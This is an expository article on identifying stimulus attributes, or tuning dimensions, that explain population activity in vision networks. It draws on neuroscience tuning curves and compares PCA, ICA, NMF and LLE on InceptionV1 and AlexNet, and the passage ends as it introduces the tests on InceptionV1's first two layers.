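# Identifying stimulus attributes that explain population activity in vision networks

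## Stimulus attributes, populations of units and explained variance

A vision network is a computer program that turns an image into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing the image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. Training on a large set of images sets the weights used in these computations, so no one decides in advance what a given unit should respond to. To find out what a layer represents, researchers therefore look for properties of the image, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between two colours, that account for most of the variation in the layer's responses from one image to the next. This idea and the related term "tuning" come from neuroscience.

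### Tuning in the brain

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines a tuning curve as a description of how the mean activity of one neuron depends on a property of the stimulus. The classic property is orientation. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cortical cells as "simple", meaning that a map of the regions where light excited or inhibited the cell roughly predicted its response to other shapes. For many of these cells, turning a slit more than 5 to 10 degrees from the preferred angle was usually enough to weaken the response greatly or abolish it. Cells one stage earlier, in the relay between eye and cortex, responded about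 equally to a moving slit at every angle. The preferred angle differed from one cortical cell to another, and no angle seemed more common than the others, so the group as a whole is characterised by tuning to orientation rather than by any one preferred angle.

Motor cortex, which helps control movement, shows the same pattern for a non-visual property, the direction of movement. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* recounts early experiments in which a monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights on a circle around it. About 75% of the cells active during the movements fired most for one preferred direction, and less the further the movement pointed from it.

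A third case is speed in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of monkey cortex that handles visual motion. Nover, Anderson and DeAngelis (2005), in *A Logarithmic, Scale-Invariant Representation of Speed in Macaque Middle Temporal Area*, analysed the responses of 501 MT neurons to fields of dots moving at up to 32 degrees of visual angle per second. A bell-shaped curve fitted the responses much better with speed on a logarithmic axis (median R² of 0.97) than on an ordinary one (0.79). The responses therefore follow ratios of speeds more closely than differences, which makes "speed" a slightly loose name for the attribute these neurons share.

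Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, drew on work of these three kinds and applied the idea to artificial networks. They call a stimulus attribute a tuning dimension when it explains much of the variance in the responses of a group of neurons. The definition sets no threshold for "much", so whether an attribute qualifies is partly a matter of judgement. A tuning dimension also describes responses without explaining how they arise. Kriegeskorte and Wei warn against treating a tuning curve as a mechanism, since context and the state of the rest of the brain also affect what a neuron does. A neuron's tuning can also change over time. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* gives examples of motor cortex neurons that prefer one direction while the animal prepares a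 movement and another during the movement itself.

### From images to a matrix

Applying the definition to a network requires a table of responses. In a convolutional network, the most common design in this field, a layer applies the same set of filters at every position of the image. One filter together with its grid of responses is a channel, and researchers usually count a channel as one unit. A layer with 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 positions produces about 800,000 numbers for a single image, 64 at each position. Those 64 numbers are the activation vector for the patch of image that the position covers.

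Dey and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They passed a million randomly chosen ImageNet pictures through the network and kept one activation vector per picture. They took each vector from a random position, excluding positions near the border, because always using the centre would have favoured whatever photographers tend to put there. The vectors are the rows of the activation matrix, which has one column per unit. Each row comes from a patch of an image, so the attributes one can hope to find are attributes of patches, which are small in early layers.

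### Variance along a direction

The total variance of the population is the sum of the variances of the matrix's columns. It equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Cov(r), the covariance matrix of the activation vector r. The off-diagonal entries of Cov(r) measure how each pair of units varies together.

A direction is a weighted combination of units that turns each activation vector into a single score. If the squared weights add up to one, the share of variance that the direction explains is the variance of the scores divided by the total variance. The simplest direction is a single unit, with a weight of one on that unit and zero on the rest.

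Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the largest share, then the direction with the largest share among those at right angles to it, and so on. The solutions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix: directions v for which Cov(r)v = λv, where the number λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance along v. With d units and the eigenvalues in descending order, the first k components explain

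(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

of the total variance. No other set of k directions allows a more accurate linear reconstruction of the data, in the sense of squared error. Other decompositions, such as independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization, put different requirements in place of maximal variance.

This calculation uses no information about the images, so a component can mix several properties of the task or stimulus, as Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Their example uses 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. The first six principal components explained 69% of the variance, but several of them reflected the stimulus, the decision and the passage of time together. Two components built specifically to follow the stimulus and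 the decision explained only 23% and were still not cleanly separated.

### Variance explained by an attribute

The share that belongs to an attribute needs a different calculation, and this one does use the images. Let s be the attribute, say orientation. Sort the images by s, average the activation vectors within each value of s, and ask how much those averages vary:

tr Cov(E[r | s]) / tr Cov(r)

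Here "tr" is the trace, and E[r | s] is the average activation vector for images with a given value of s. As a function of s, this average is the population's tuning curve, with one curve per unit. The ratio is 0 if the average is the same for every value of s and 1 if s determines every response.

Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, studied this ratio as a general measure of how strongly an input affects an output with many parts. They proved that it stays the same under any rotation of the output space, and that it is the only measure in a broad family of weighted alternatives that does. An attribute's share in a network is therefore the same whether we describe the layer by its units or by another set of perpendicular axes. The share is also the same whether we group the images by speed or by the logarithm of speed, provided the grouping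 is fine enough, because both put the same images together.

When the attributes vary independently, the total variance splits exactly into a part for one attribute, a part for the others and a part for their interaction. Attributes rarely vary independently in photographs. Blue patches, for example, tend to be smooth and to lie near the top of the picture, so the same variance can be attributed to both colour and texture, and their shares may add up to more than 100%. An ordinary trained network always gives the same response to the same image, so image identity, treated as an attribute, explains all the variance. The ratio is therefore informative only for attributes much simpler than the image itself, with many images for each value.

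### Four units tuned to orientation

A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Take four units with preferred orientations φ of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, where 0 is horizontal, and let each respond to a line at angle θ with

1 + cos 2(θ − φ).

The response is 2 at the preferred angle and 0 at right angles to it. The cosine includes a factor of 2 because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. Every angle occurs equally often, and nothing else about the image changes.

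| Angle of line | Unit 0° | Unit 45° | Unit 90° | Unit 135° | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.5 | 1.87 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 45° | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 135° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 150° | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.71 | −1.22 |

Each unit has a variance of ½, so the total variance of the four units is 2. The angle θ determines all four responses, so E[r | θ] = r and orientation explains 100% of the variance.

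PCA, by contrast, gives two components that each explain 50% of the variance, and neither is orientation. The responses of the 0° and 90° units always change by equal amounts in opposite directions, as do those of the 45° and 135° units, and units from different pairs are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first component is the difference between the 0° and 90° responses divided by √2, which equals √2 cos 2θ. The second is the same difference for the other pair, √2 sin 2θ. Lines at 30° and 150° lean in opposite directions, but both score 0.71 on the first component. Recovering the angle requires both scores, which trace a circle as the line turns, with 2θ as the position on the circle.

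Because the eigenvalues are equal, any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would explain the variance equally well. But the equal eigenvalues don't cause the mismatch. If the first unit's response is tripled, the circle becomes an ellipse and the components explain 83% and 17% of the variance, but orientation still explains all of it and neither component is orientation.

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify where a response lies, which is one for a ring. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the responses, or most of their variance. For a ring it is at least two, and it can be much higher if the ring is bent. In one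 of their examples, responses to gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) in mouse visual cortex are organised along a circular variable, the orientation. In another, the activity of mouse head-direction cells, which signal which way the animal faces, forms a ring so twisted that its embedding dimension is much larger than one.

Kriegeskorte and Wei show that sharper tuning bends the ring further. Suppose sixteen evenly spaced units replace the four, and each responds with the fourth power of the earlier formula, which narrows the range of angles that excite it. The first four components then explain about 39%, 39%, 10% and 10% of the variance, so all four are needed to reach 90%, even though there is still only one attribute. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) shows a related result for networks whose activity unfolds over time, where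 a computation with few variables can generate activity with many dimensions.

The mismatch also runs the other way. If the contrast of the line shown to the four units varies independently of its angle, multiplying every response by 0.5 in half the images and by 1.5 in the other half, orientation explains 57% of the variance, contrast 29% and their interaction 14%. PCA gives three components, which explain 36%, 36% and 29% of the variance. The third is contrast. The first two carry orientation, but contrast scales them, so an intermediate score on the first could come from a low-contrast horizontal line or a high-contrast slanted one. Counting components would therefore suggest three attributes instead of two, and treating the largest component as a single attribute would mislabel it.

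All these percentages of explained variance depend on the images shown as well as on the units. If the four units are shown only horizontal and vertical lines, one component explains all the variance. Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) measured this effect in monkeys in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*. They counted the dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance, and found that responses to drifting gratings of two neighbouring orientations occupied 1.62 times as many dimensions as responses to one orientation. Responses to a film of natural scenes occupied more dimensions than responses to a film of gratings, and responses to visual noise occupied more still.

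### Finding, naming and testing

Describing a layer in this way takes three steps, and studies differ mostly in how they carry them out. The first is to find a candidate dimension, either by varying an attribute that researchers already suspect or by decomposing the activation matrix. The second is to name the dimension if it came from a decomposition, which provides only a list of weights. The third is to test the name on images that were not used to choose it.

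The first two are easy to confuse. Dey and colleagues treat each component from their decomposition as a tuning dimension, then look at images along it to see what changes. They acknowledge that this interpretation is subjective and that people most easily notice the change they expect. The four units show how such an interpretation could go wrong. Someone who compares the extremes of the first component sees horizontal lines at one end and vertical lines at the other, and may well label it "orientation". Testing lines at 30 and 150 degrees would expose the error, since the component gives them the same score. The narrower label "horizontal versus vertical" would pass that test, but this would not establish that the network relies on the component for its output.

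## Experiments that vary one attribute at a time

The most direct way to find a candidate dimension is to guess an attribute and test it. A researcher makes images that differ only in that attribute, passes them through the network and plots each unit's response against the attribute's value. Neuroscientists have long used this method. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of the plots, in which a flat curve means the cell's response carries no information about the attribute and a peak means the cell is selective for a particular value. Working backwards from responses to complex images is harder because it requires a model that predicts those responses and then an analysis of that model.

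### Designing the stimuli

The images usually come from a formula or a drawing program with one adjustable number per attribute. *IRIS* (2026), a study of orientation in vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between them), uses striped patches that fade towards their edges. The pattern at each point is

c · cos(2πf·x′ + p) · exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²)

where x′ and y′ are the point's distances from the centre of the patch along axes turned by an angle θ. The number f sets how fine the stripes are, p shifts them sideways, σ sets the size of the patch and c its contrast. Changing θ alone turns the stripes and leaves everything else as it was. If the response changes, the angle must be the cause. Photographs rarely allow that conclusion, since their horizontal edges may also differ from their vertical ones in length, colour and position.

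When an experiment varies one attribute, its conclusion holds only for the values at which the other attributes were fixed. A unit that responds only to fine stripes will seem insensitive to orientation if every grating is coarse.

A sweep of one attribute also cannot measure that attribute's share of the variance. If only the angle varies, it explains 100% of the variance, however small that variance is. The share becomes informative when other things vary too, either in a grid of synthetic images or in photographs.

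### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) applied the method to ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They started with photographs that strongly activated one of the units, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten. Each unit's response peaked at a preferred orientation and fell off on either side, and as one unit's response faded, another's grew.

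Most other attributes of a photograph are harder to change than its rotation, so the next experiment used curves drawn by a program that set orientation and radius separately. The best drawings raised a unit's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ImageNet images. Plotted against both attributes, the responses formed a triangle, because a tight curve activated a unit over a wider range of orientations than a shallow one. This happens because a tight arc contains many orientations, while a straight line has only one. Varying orientation at a single radius would not have revealed this interaction. The triangle also had ragged edges, where barely visible changes to a drawing changed the response by several standard deviations, a sensitivity that the smooth bumps don't show.

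The units also responded weakly to straight edges, so they might detect any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. Responses were strongest when the angle most resembled a curve at the preferred orientation, and they grew as the researchers replaced the corner with increasingly round arcs. Colour and filling made little difference.

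Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, explain why a single attribute can describe all ten units. The units are roughly rotated copies of one another, so rotating the image has about the same effect as reordering the units. If h is the tuning curve they share, a unit with preferred angle φ responds to a curve at angle θ with

h(θ − φ).

One tuning curve and ten preferred angles then replace ten separate descriptions, as in the example of four units above. The real family is less regular, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in its coverage. "Double curve" units, which respond to two different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve detectors in some of the gaps by looking at combinations of units.

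Even in a complete family of curve detectors, orientation would not be the main source of variance in responses to photographs. The detectors are active at only about 10% of image positions. Where there is a curve, its orientation determines which detectors respond, but elsewhere orientation is undefined. Dey and colleagues cite curve orientation as a tuning dimension that researchers found by hand. The tuning curves make that reasonable, but they do not measure how much variance orientation explains.

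Cammarata and colleagues checked one unit, number 379, against photographs. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are rare, so the researchers also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, and visualisations of the unit's inputs showed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had classed as unrelated. Their explanation is plausible, but the 55% figure is based on one person's labels for one unit.

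In the next layer, mixed4a, "tilted circle" describes unit 406 better than "upward-facing curve", because the photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The curve label came from tests with synthetic curves, and it left the unit's extra responses at two other angles unexplained.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) returned to the same curves, using a trained decomposition that represents activations with small blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block in InceptionV1 stayed active as a synthetic curve rotated through the full circle. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per rotation accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's response. Each wave needs two perpendicular axes, so six axes capture only 89% of the variation that this one attribute produces.

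### Families sorted by hand and paths through an atlas

The curve study took months, but researchers inspected most units in the early layers of InceptionV1 more quickly. They looked at a unit's connections to neighbouring layers, images synthesised to activate it and photographs that activated it. They then sorted all 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. According to Dey and colleagues, the first layer had a family of Gabor filters (which respond to small striped patches), a family of colour-contrast units and some units that fitted neither. The second layer added families for hatched textures, low-frequency patterns and single colours, among others.

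Members of a family differ in attributes such as orientation for line detectors and size for circle detectors, with larger circle detectors in later layers. Olah and colleagues also describe units that respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, with variants for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, while mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

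Two attributes of a family are sometimes linked. A colour-contrast unit responds to one hue on one side of an edge and the opposite hue on the other. Swapping the hues has the same effect as rotating the edge 180 degrees, so neither hue nor orientation alone describes what the unit prefers.

The sorting produced hypotheses more than it tested them. The researchers spent only a few minutes on some units and regarded some of the families as categories of convenience. By mixed3b, many units had no simple description. But the families in the first two layers were clear enough that Dey and colleagues later used them as a reference when they tried to recover the attributes automatically.

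Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, looked for attributes deeper in the network, in the layer mixed4c, without choosing any in advance. They collected a million activation vectors and used the UMAP algorithm to arrange them on a flat map with similar vectors close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and synthesised an image to represent each average. They traced paths across the map by hand, following these images. One path through a region of fruit seemed to follow the size and number of the fruits, and one through a region of people went from a single person to a crowd. Others went from water through beach to rocky cliffs, and from sharp to blurred foliage.

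Dey and colleagues also count the paths for fruit, people and blur as tuning dimensions, because an attribute changes along each. This standard is looser than their own definition, since no one measured how much of the variance these attributes explain. Carter and colleagues caution that they drew the paths after the fact on a two-dimensional map, without knowing what course the paths take through the original space of hundreds of units. The fruit path also mixes two attributes, the number of fruits and their size. A controlled experiment could separate them by varying the number while keeping the size constant. Blur would be even easier to test, because an experimenter can blur a photograph of foliage step by step.

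### Shapes from monkey experiments in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the same shapes that earlier experiments had shown to monkeys. Those experiments had recorded 109 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system, while the animals viewed 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images. Pospisil and colleagues presented the images to AlexNet as white shapes on black and analysed 22,096 of its units.

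They described each unit with a model that neuroscientists had developed for V4. The model represents a shape by points along its boundary, each with a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp bulge, and an angular position a around the shape's centre. The predicted response is

k · max [ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

with the maximum taken over the boundary points. A unit therefore has a preferred curvature μ_c and a preferred position μ_a, the two σ values set how selective it is for each, and k scales the result. Only the boundary point closest to the preference counts. For each unit, the researchers tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the responses.

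For example, a model of tuning for sharp bulges at the upper left had a correlation of 0.78 with the responses of unit 113 in the second layer, so it explains about 60% of the unit's variance across the shapes. The median correlation for the V4 neurons was 0.48, or about 23% of the variance, and the medians for AlexNet's layers from the second onwards were somewhat higher. Noise lowers the correlations for neurons but not for AlexNet's units, whose responses don't vary between trials. After a correction for this noise, V4 had a higher median than any layer.

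The fits depended on training. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only 14% of units reached a correlation of 0.5. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes reduced the correlation to below 0.07 for 99% of units, so the model can't fit just any set of responses. However, 13% of units didn't respond to any of the shapes and another 7% responded to only one, so part of the network remained untested. The researchers excluded units whose responses were sparser than those in V4.

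A V4 neuron also keeps its preference when a shape moves within the area it responds to. To measure this, Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes sideways and calculated

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. The result is 1 if the pattern of preferences stays the same everywhere and 0 if the patterns are uncorrelated. Unit 113 did poorly on this test. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among them bore almost no relation to those at the centre. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had medians that roughly matched or exceeded that of a sample of 39 V4 neurons.

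The reviewers, whose comments the journal published with the paper, thought the results were predictable. They argued that brains and networks both adapt to natural images, and that convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position by design. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the untrained network has the same design but much lower invariance. This answers the second objection well. The first is harder to dismiss, but it affects only how surprising the match is, not whether it exists.

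### From drawings to photographs

A label that fits a set of drawings may be wrong for photographs. To check for this, Pospisil and colleagues took the ten candidates in each of seven layers with the best combination of model fit and invariance, and found which of 50,000 photographs activated them most and least. Unit 113 turned out to respond to lines at a particular angle. Shapes with a bulge at the upper left had activated it because they have long edges running towards that point. Other second-layer candidates responded as strongly to the texture of a bedspread as to the outline of an object.

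The label fit better in the third to fifth layers. One unit there responded to the lower edges of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last three layers, shape seems to be only one of several attributes that matter. The best photograph produced four to five times the response of the best drawn shape in the sixth and seventh layers, and more than eight times in the eighth, compared with about twice in the second to fourth. These deep units' shape preferences still suited their categories, so the drawings revealed part of their tuning. Colour, texture and background may account for much of the rest.

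Experiments on V4 give some reason to trust results from simple shapes. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (2016) reports that V4 neurons are also selective for curved contours when researchers infer selectivity from responses to natural images. The same images yield selectivity for straight contours in V1, an earlier area, so the curvature is unlikely to be an artefact of the images. *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* (2024) uses contours extracted from natural images, a compromise between drawings and whole photographs, and measures each contour's closure, curvature, symmetry and orientation.

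Three-dimensional rendering lets researchers make more realistic images while still controlling what changes. Fel and colleagues used it to study DINOv3, a recent vision model that learns from images without labels. They first decomposed its activations into blocks using photographs, then rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun around and above them. Two blocks varied notably with the light on all twelve. One varied with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, at every height of the sun, and the other with the amount of cast shadow. The researchers selected and checked the blocks on the same renders, so new scenes would provide a stronger test. The decomposition produced the candidate blocks, but the researchers still had to guess that lighting might explain some of them, and the renders could not have identified a block that varies with an attribute they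 held constant.

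## Finding attributes by decomposing activations, tested on known answers

Decomposing activations can turn up candidate attributes that nobody thought to vary. Dey and colleagues use this idea in what they describe as the first general unsupervised method for finding a layer's tuning dimensions. They fit a decomposition to the activation matrix and make a row of synthetic images for each component. A person then names whatever changes along the row. They tested the method on a set of filters whose attributes they had chosen, and then on two layers of InceptionV1 that other researchers had already sorted by hand.

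### From a component to a row of images

A decomposition replaces each activation vector with a shorter list of scores, one per component. For each component, Dey and colleagues take 32 evenly spaced scores between the lowest and the highest in the data and turn each one back into an activation vector. For PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), the vector is

a = m + t·d

where t is the score, d is the component's direction and m is the average activation vector. The middle of the row represents the average, and the researchers read the two ends as opposite concepts. They also tried spacing the scores so that equal shares of the data fell between neighbours, but most activations are zero or nearly zero, so this produced too many points near the middle.

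The mathematics does not guarantee that the two ends of a component belong to one attribute that a person would recognise. *BrainExplore* (2025), a study of human brain scans, takes the more cautious approach of splitting every PCA and ICA component into a positive and a negative version and interpreting each separately.

The next step turns each vector into a picture. An optimiser adjusts an image until the layer's responses to it resemble a, as measured by

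(1/P) Σ a·a′ₚ / (‖a‖ ‖a′ₚ‖)

where a′ₚ is the activation vector at position p and P is the number of positions. Each term is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Because the image has to match a at every position, it fills with a texture. Matching a at a single position gave pictures that were harder to interpret. The researchers adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, since adjusting pixels gave something like noise.

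In the first layer of InceptionV1, one row from ICA shows vertical edges getting closer together, which the researchers labelled frequency. Another row, which they labelled phase, shows edges that go from dark to light becoming edges that go from light to dark.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the method can miss an attribute that changes only the length of the response vector. The study does not discuss this limitation. In the earlier four-unit example, where the lines varied in contrast, the contrast component pointed in the same direction as the average response. Every point along it would give the optimiser the same target, so the row would show no change, even though contrast explained 29% of the variance.

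### Independent components

PCA picks directions by variance, and the resulting scores are uncorrelated. ICA looks for scores that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write the model as

x = As

where x is the measured vector with its average subtracted, s is a list of hidden sources and each column of A is the direction of one source. Both A and s are unknown. Their illustration is a room with two speakers and two microphones, where each microphone records a different mixture of the voices and ICA has to separate them.

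To show that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, Hyvärinen and Oja use four equally likely pairs of values: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Apart from scale, these are the scores the four units gave on the two principal components for lines at 45, 135, 0 and 90 degrees. The two scores are uncorrelated, but whenever one is at an extreme, the other must be zero.

ICA finds the sources by looking for scores that don't follow a bell curve. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the best candidates for unmixed sources. One measure is kurtosis, which for a score y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

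E[y⁴] − 3

and equals zero for a Gaussian. A few extreme values can change kurtosis greatly, so practical algorithms often prefer

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])², with G(u) = log cosh u

where ν is a Gaussian variable. The data first go through whitening, a step that makes the variables uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. After that, only a rotation remains to be found. If some sources are Gaussian, ICA can't separate them from each other, because a cloud of Gaussian points looks the same after any rotation.

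For the four lines above, the scores on the principal components have a kurtosis of −1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns every score into +1 or −1, with a kurtosis of −2, and makes the two scores independent. One component then separates lines at 0 and 45 degrees from lines at 90 and 135, and the other separates 0 and 135 from 45 and 90. This solution is better by ICA's criterion, but neither component is orientation. If lines occur equally often at every angle, the kurtosis is −1.5 along every axis, so ICA cannot distinguish among the axes.

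ICA directions need not be perpendicular in activation space. Their order and sign are arbitrary, so the "first" component need not be the one with the most variance. Since the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the share of variance that a component explains is the squared length of its column in A divided by the total variance. Dey and colleagues don't report these shares, so it is unclear which of their components meet their definition's requirement of accounting for much of the variance.

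### Parts and neighbourhoods

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates the activation matrix V as a product WH, where W contains the scores and H the components. It minimises

‖V − WH‖²

on the condition that neither W nor H contains a negative number. PCA and ICA can cancel part of one component by subtracting another, but NMF can only add. The components need not be perpendicular or independent.

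Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) represents each image as a sum of components, without subtracting any, and this sometimes gives recognisable parts. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* reproduces a result in which NMF breaks aligned photographs of faces into eyes, noses and mouths. On less well-aligned faces, it gives whole faces instead. On patches of natural scenes, it gives round blobs, so it can miss orientation even in images full of edges. Oriented edges appear only after Hoyer adds a requirement that few components be active in each patch.

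Locally linear embedding (LLE) works differently from the other three methods, because its dimensions don't correspond to fixed directions in activation space. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Embedding and its Variants*, describe its three steps. LLE first finds the k nearest neighbours of each activation vector xᵢ. It then finds the weights that best rebuild each vector from its neighbours, by minimising

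Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ‖², with Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

where the inner sums run over the neighbours of xᵢ. Finally, it keeps these weights and looks for short vectors yᵢ that fit them as well as possible, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ‖²

where the yᵢ must average zero and have the identity matrix as their covariance. Without that last condition, the best solution would be to put every point in the same place.

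PCA preserves as much of the overall variance as it can, whereas LLE preserves the relations between close neighbours, which lets it flatten a curved surface. But LLE's covariance condition gives every dimension the same variance, so a dimension's variance no longer shows how much of the original activity it explains.

### A bank of 28 filters

To compare the four methods, Dey and colleagues built a bank of 28 Gabor filters, the same number as in the first layer of InceptionV1. Each filter was a grey striped patch of 7 by 7 pixels. They randomly set its frequency between 0.2 and 0.3 cycles per pixel, its angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and its phase, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall, between −90 and 90 degrees. The correct attributes for the methods to find were therefore frequency, angle and phase.

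The researchers ran each method with three components and again with six. In both runs, ICA recovered all three attributes, while PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. NMF and LLE recovered none of them. The images along an NMF component showed no meaningful variation, and those along an LLE component differed greatly but followed no visible pattern.

The researchers suggest that NMF may have failed because it doesn't allow negative values. The formulas for the visualisation step suggest another explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of the study. NMF doesn't subtract the average, so if the other scores stay at zero, all points along a component are multiples of it and have the same direction. Cosine similarity treats them as the same target, so the images would look alike whatever NMF had found. Comparing different NMF components with each other, or using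 a measure that takes length into account, would be a fairer test.

The test of LLE has a similar weakness. The method has to turn points on its new axes back into activation vectors. The study used scikit-learn, whose 2020 documentation page, *sklearn.manifold.LocallyLinearEmbedding*, lists no function for this, and the researchers don't say how they did it. Ghojogh and colleagues describe an approximation that finds a point's nearest neighbours among the data points on the new axes, works out the weights that rebuild the point from them, and applies those weights to the neighbours' original vectors. Evenly spaced points along an axis may also lie far from any real data, in which case their neighbours could change abruptly from one point to the next, which would produce the kind of unrelated images that the researchers saw. The results for NMF and LLE are therefore weak evidence about the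 decompositions themselves.

### Why PCA missed angle

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components must be perpendicular, a restriction that ICA lacks. This is possible, since PCA can't give angle and frequency each their own axis if the changes in activity they cause aren't perpendicular.

According to scikit-learn's *FastICA* documentation, when the user asks for n components, the whitening step projects the data onto the first n principal components. ICA and PCA with three components therefore describe the same three-dimensional part of activation space and explain the same total variance. So ICA must have succeeded because of how its axes are placed or how people read the images, not because it reached activity that PCA had left out.

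The four-unit example suggests a different explanation, that angle is circular and no straight axis can represent a full circle. This explanation is an inference from the study's design and doesn't appear in the study. For lines at all angles, the first component of the four units runs from the response to a horizontal line, (2, 1, 0, 1), to the response to a vertical line, (0, 1, 2, 1). The midpoint is (1, 1, 1, 1), which no single line produces. A line at 45 degrees, for example, would give (1, 2, 1, 0). The row of images should therefore fade from horizontal to vertical through a mixture or a patch without a clear direction, and a reader might not recognise this as a change of angle.

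This explanation is doubtful because circularity should have made both methods fail. ICA scores are also weighted sums of the units, so one ICA component can't represent a full circle either.

The circularity of orientation may not have been much of an obstacle for either of them, since the filters covered only half of the possible angles. If the four units are shown only lines between 0 and 90 degrees, the first principal component explains 84% of the variance, and its score falls steadily from 1.41 to −1.41 as the line turns. The average response is closest to the response to a line at 45 degrees, and the row of images would seem to show a line turning from about 16 to 74 degrees. The photographs shown to the filter bank also contained edges at other angles, but an edge at 135 degrees is at least 45 degrees from every filter's preferred angle, so it should have activated the bank only weakly.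 Like orientation, phase is circular and the bank covered half of its range, but PCA still recovered it.

The results for InceptionV1 count against both explanations in their simplest form. PCA recovered angle in both layers the researchers examined, even though its components were still perpendicular and angle was still circular. But PCA had 16 components there instead of three or six, so it had more chances to produce one that someone would label "angle".

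A third possibility is that PCA mixed the attributes because it uses only variances and correlations. Suppose two independent attributes affect activity along perpendicular directions and explain equal amounts of variance. PCA's axes could match those directions, but any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would meet its criterion equally well. ICA can still separate the attributes if their scores are not Gaussian. This possibility would also help explain why PCA recovered frequency but not angle, even though the filters covered a narrow band of frequencies and a wide range of angles.

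The published results don't show whether orthogonality or mixing is the problem. One could test orthogonality by searching the same three-dimensional space for the least Gaussian directions while keeping them perpendicular. If angle still appeared, orthogonality wouldn't be the problem. To test the effect of circularity, one could build a second bank whose filters cover all 180 degrees and see whether ICA also loses angle.

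### The first two layers of InceptionV1

A trained network doesn't come with a list of correct attributes, so Dey and colleagues based theirs on the families into which other researchers had sorted the units by hand. They chose frequency, angle and phase for the Gabor family, and green against purple, orange against blue, green against red, and blue against red for the colour-contrast family. They looked for the same seven attributes in both layers.

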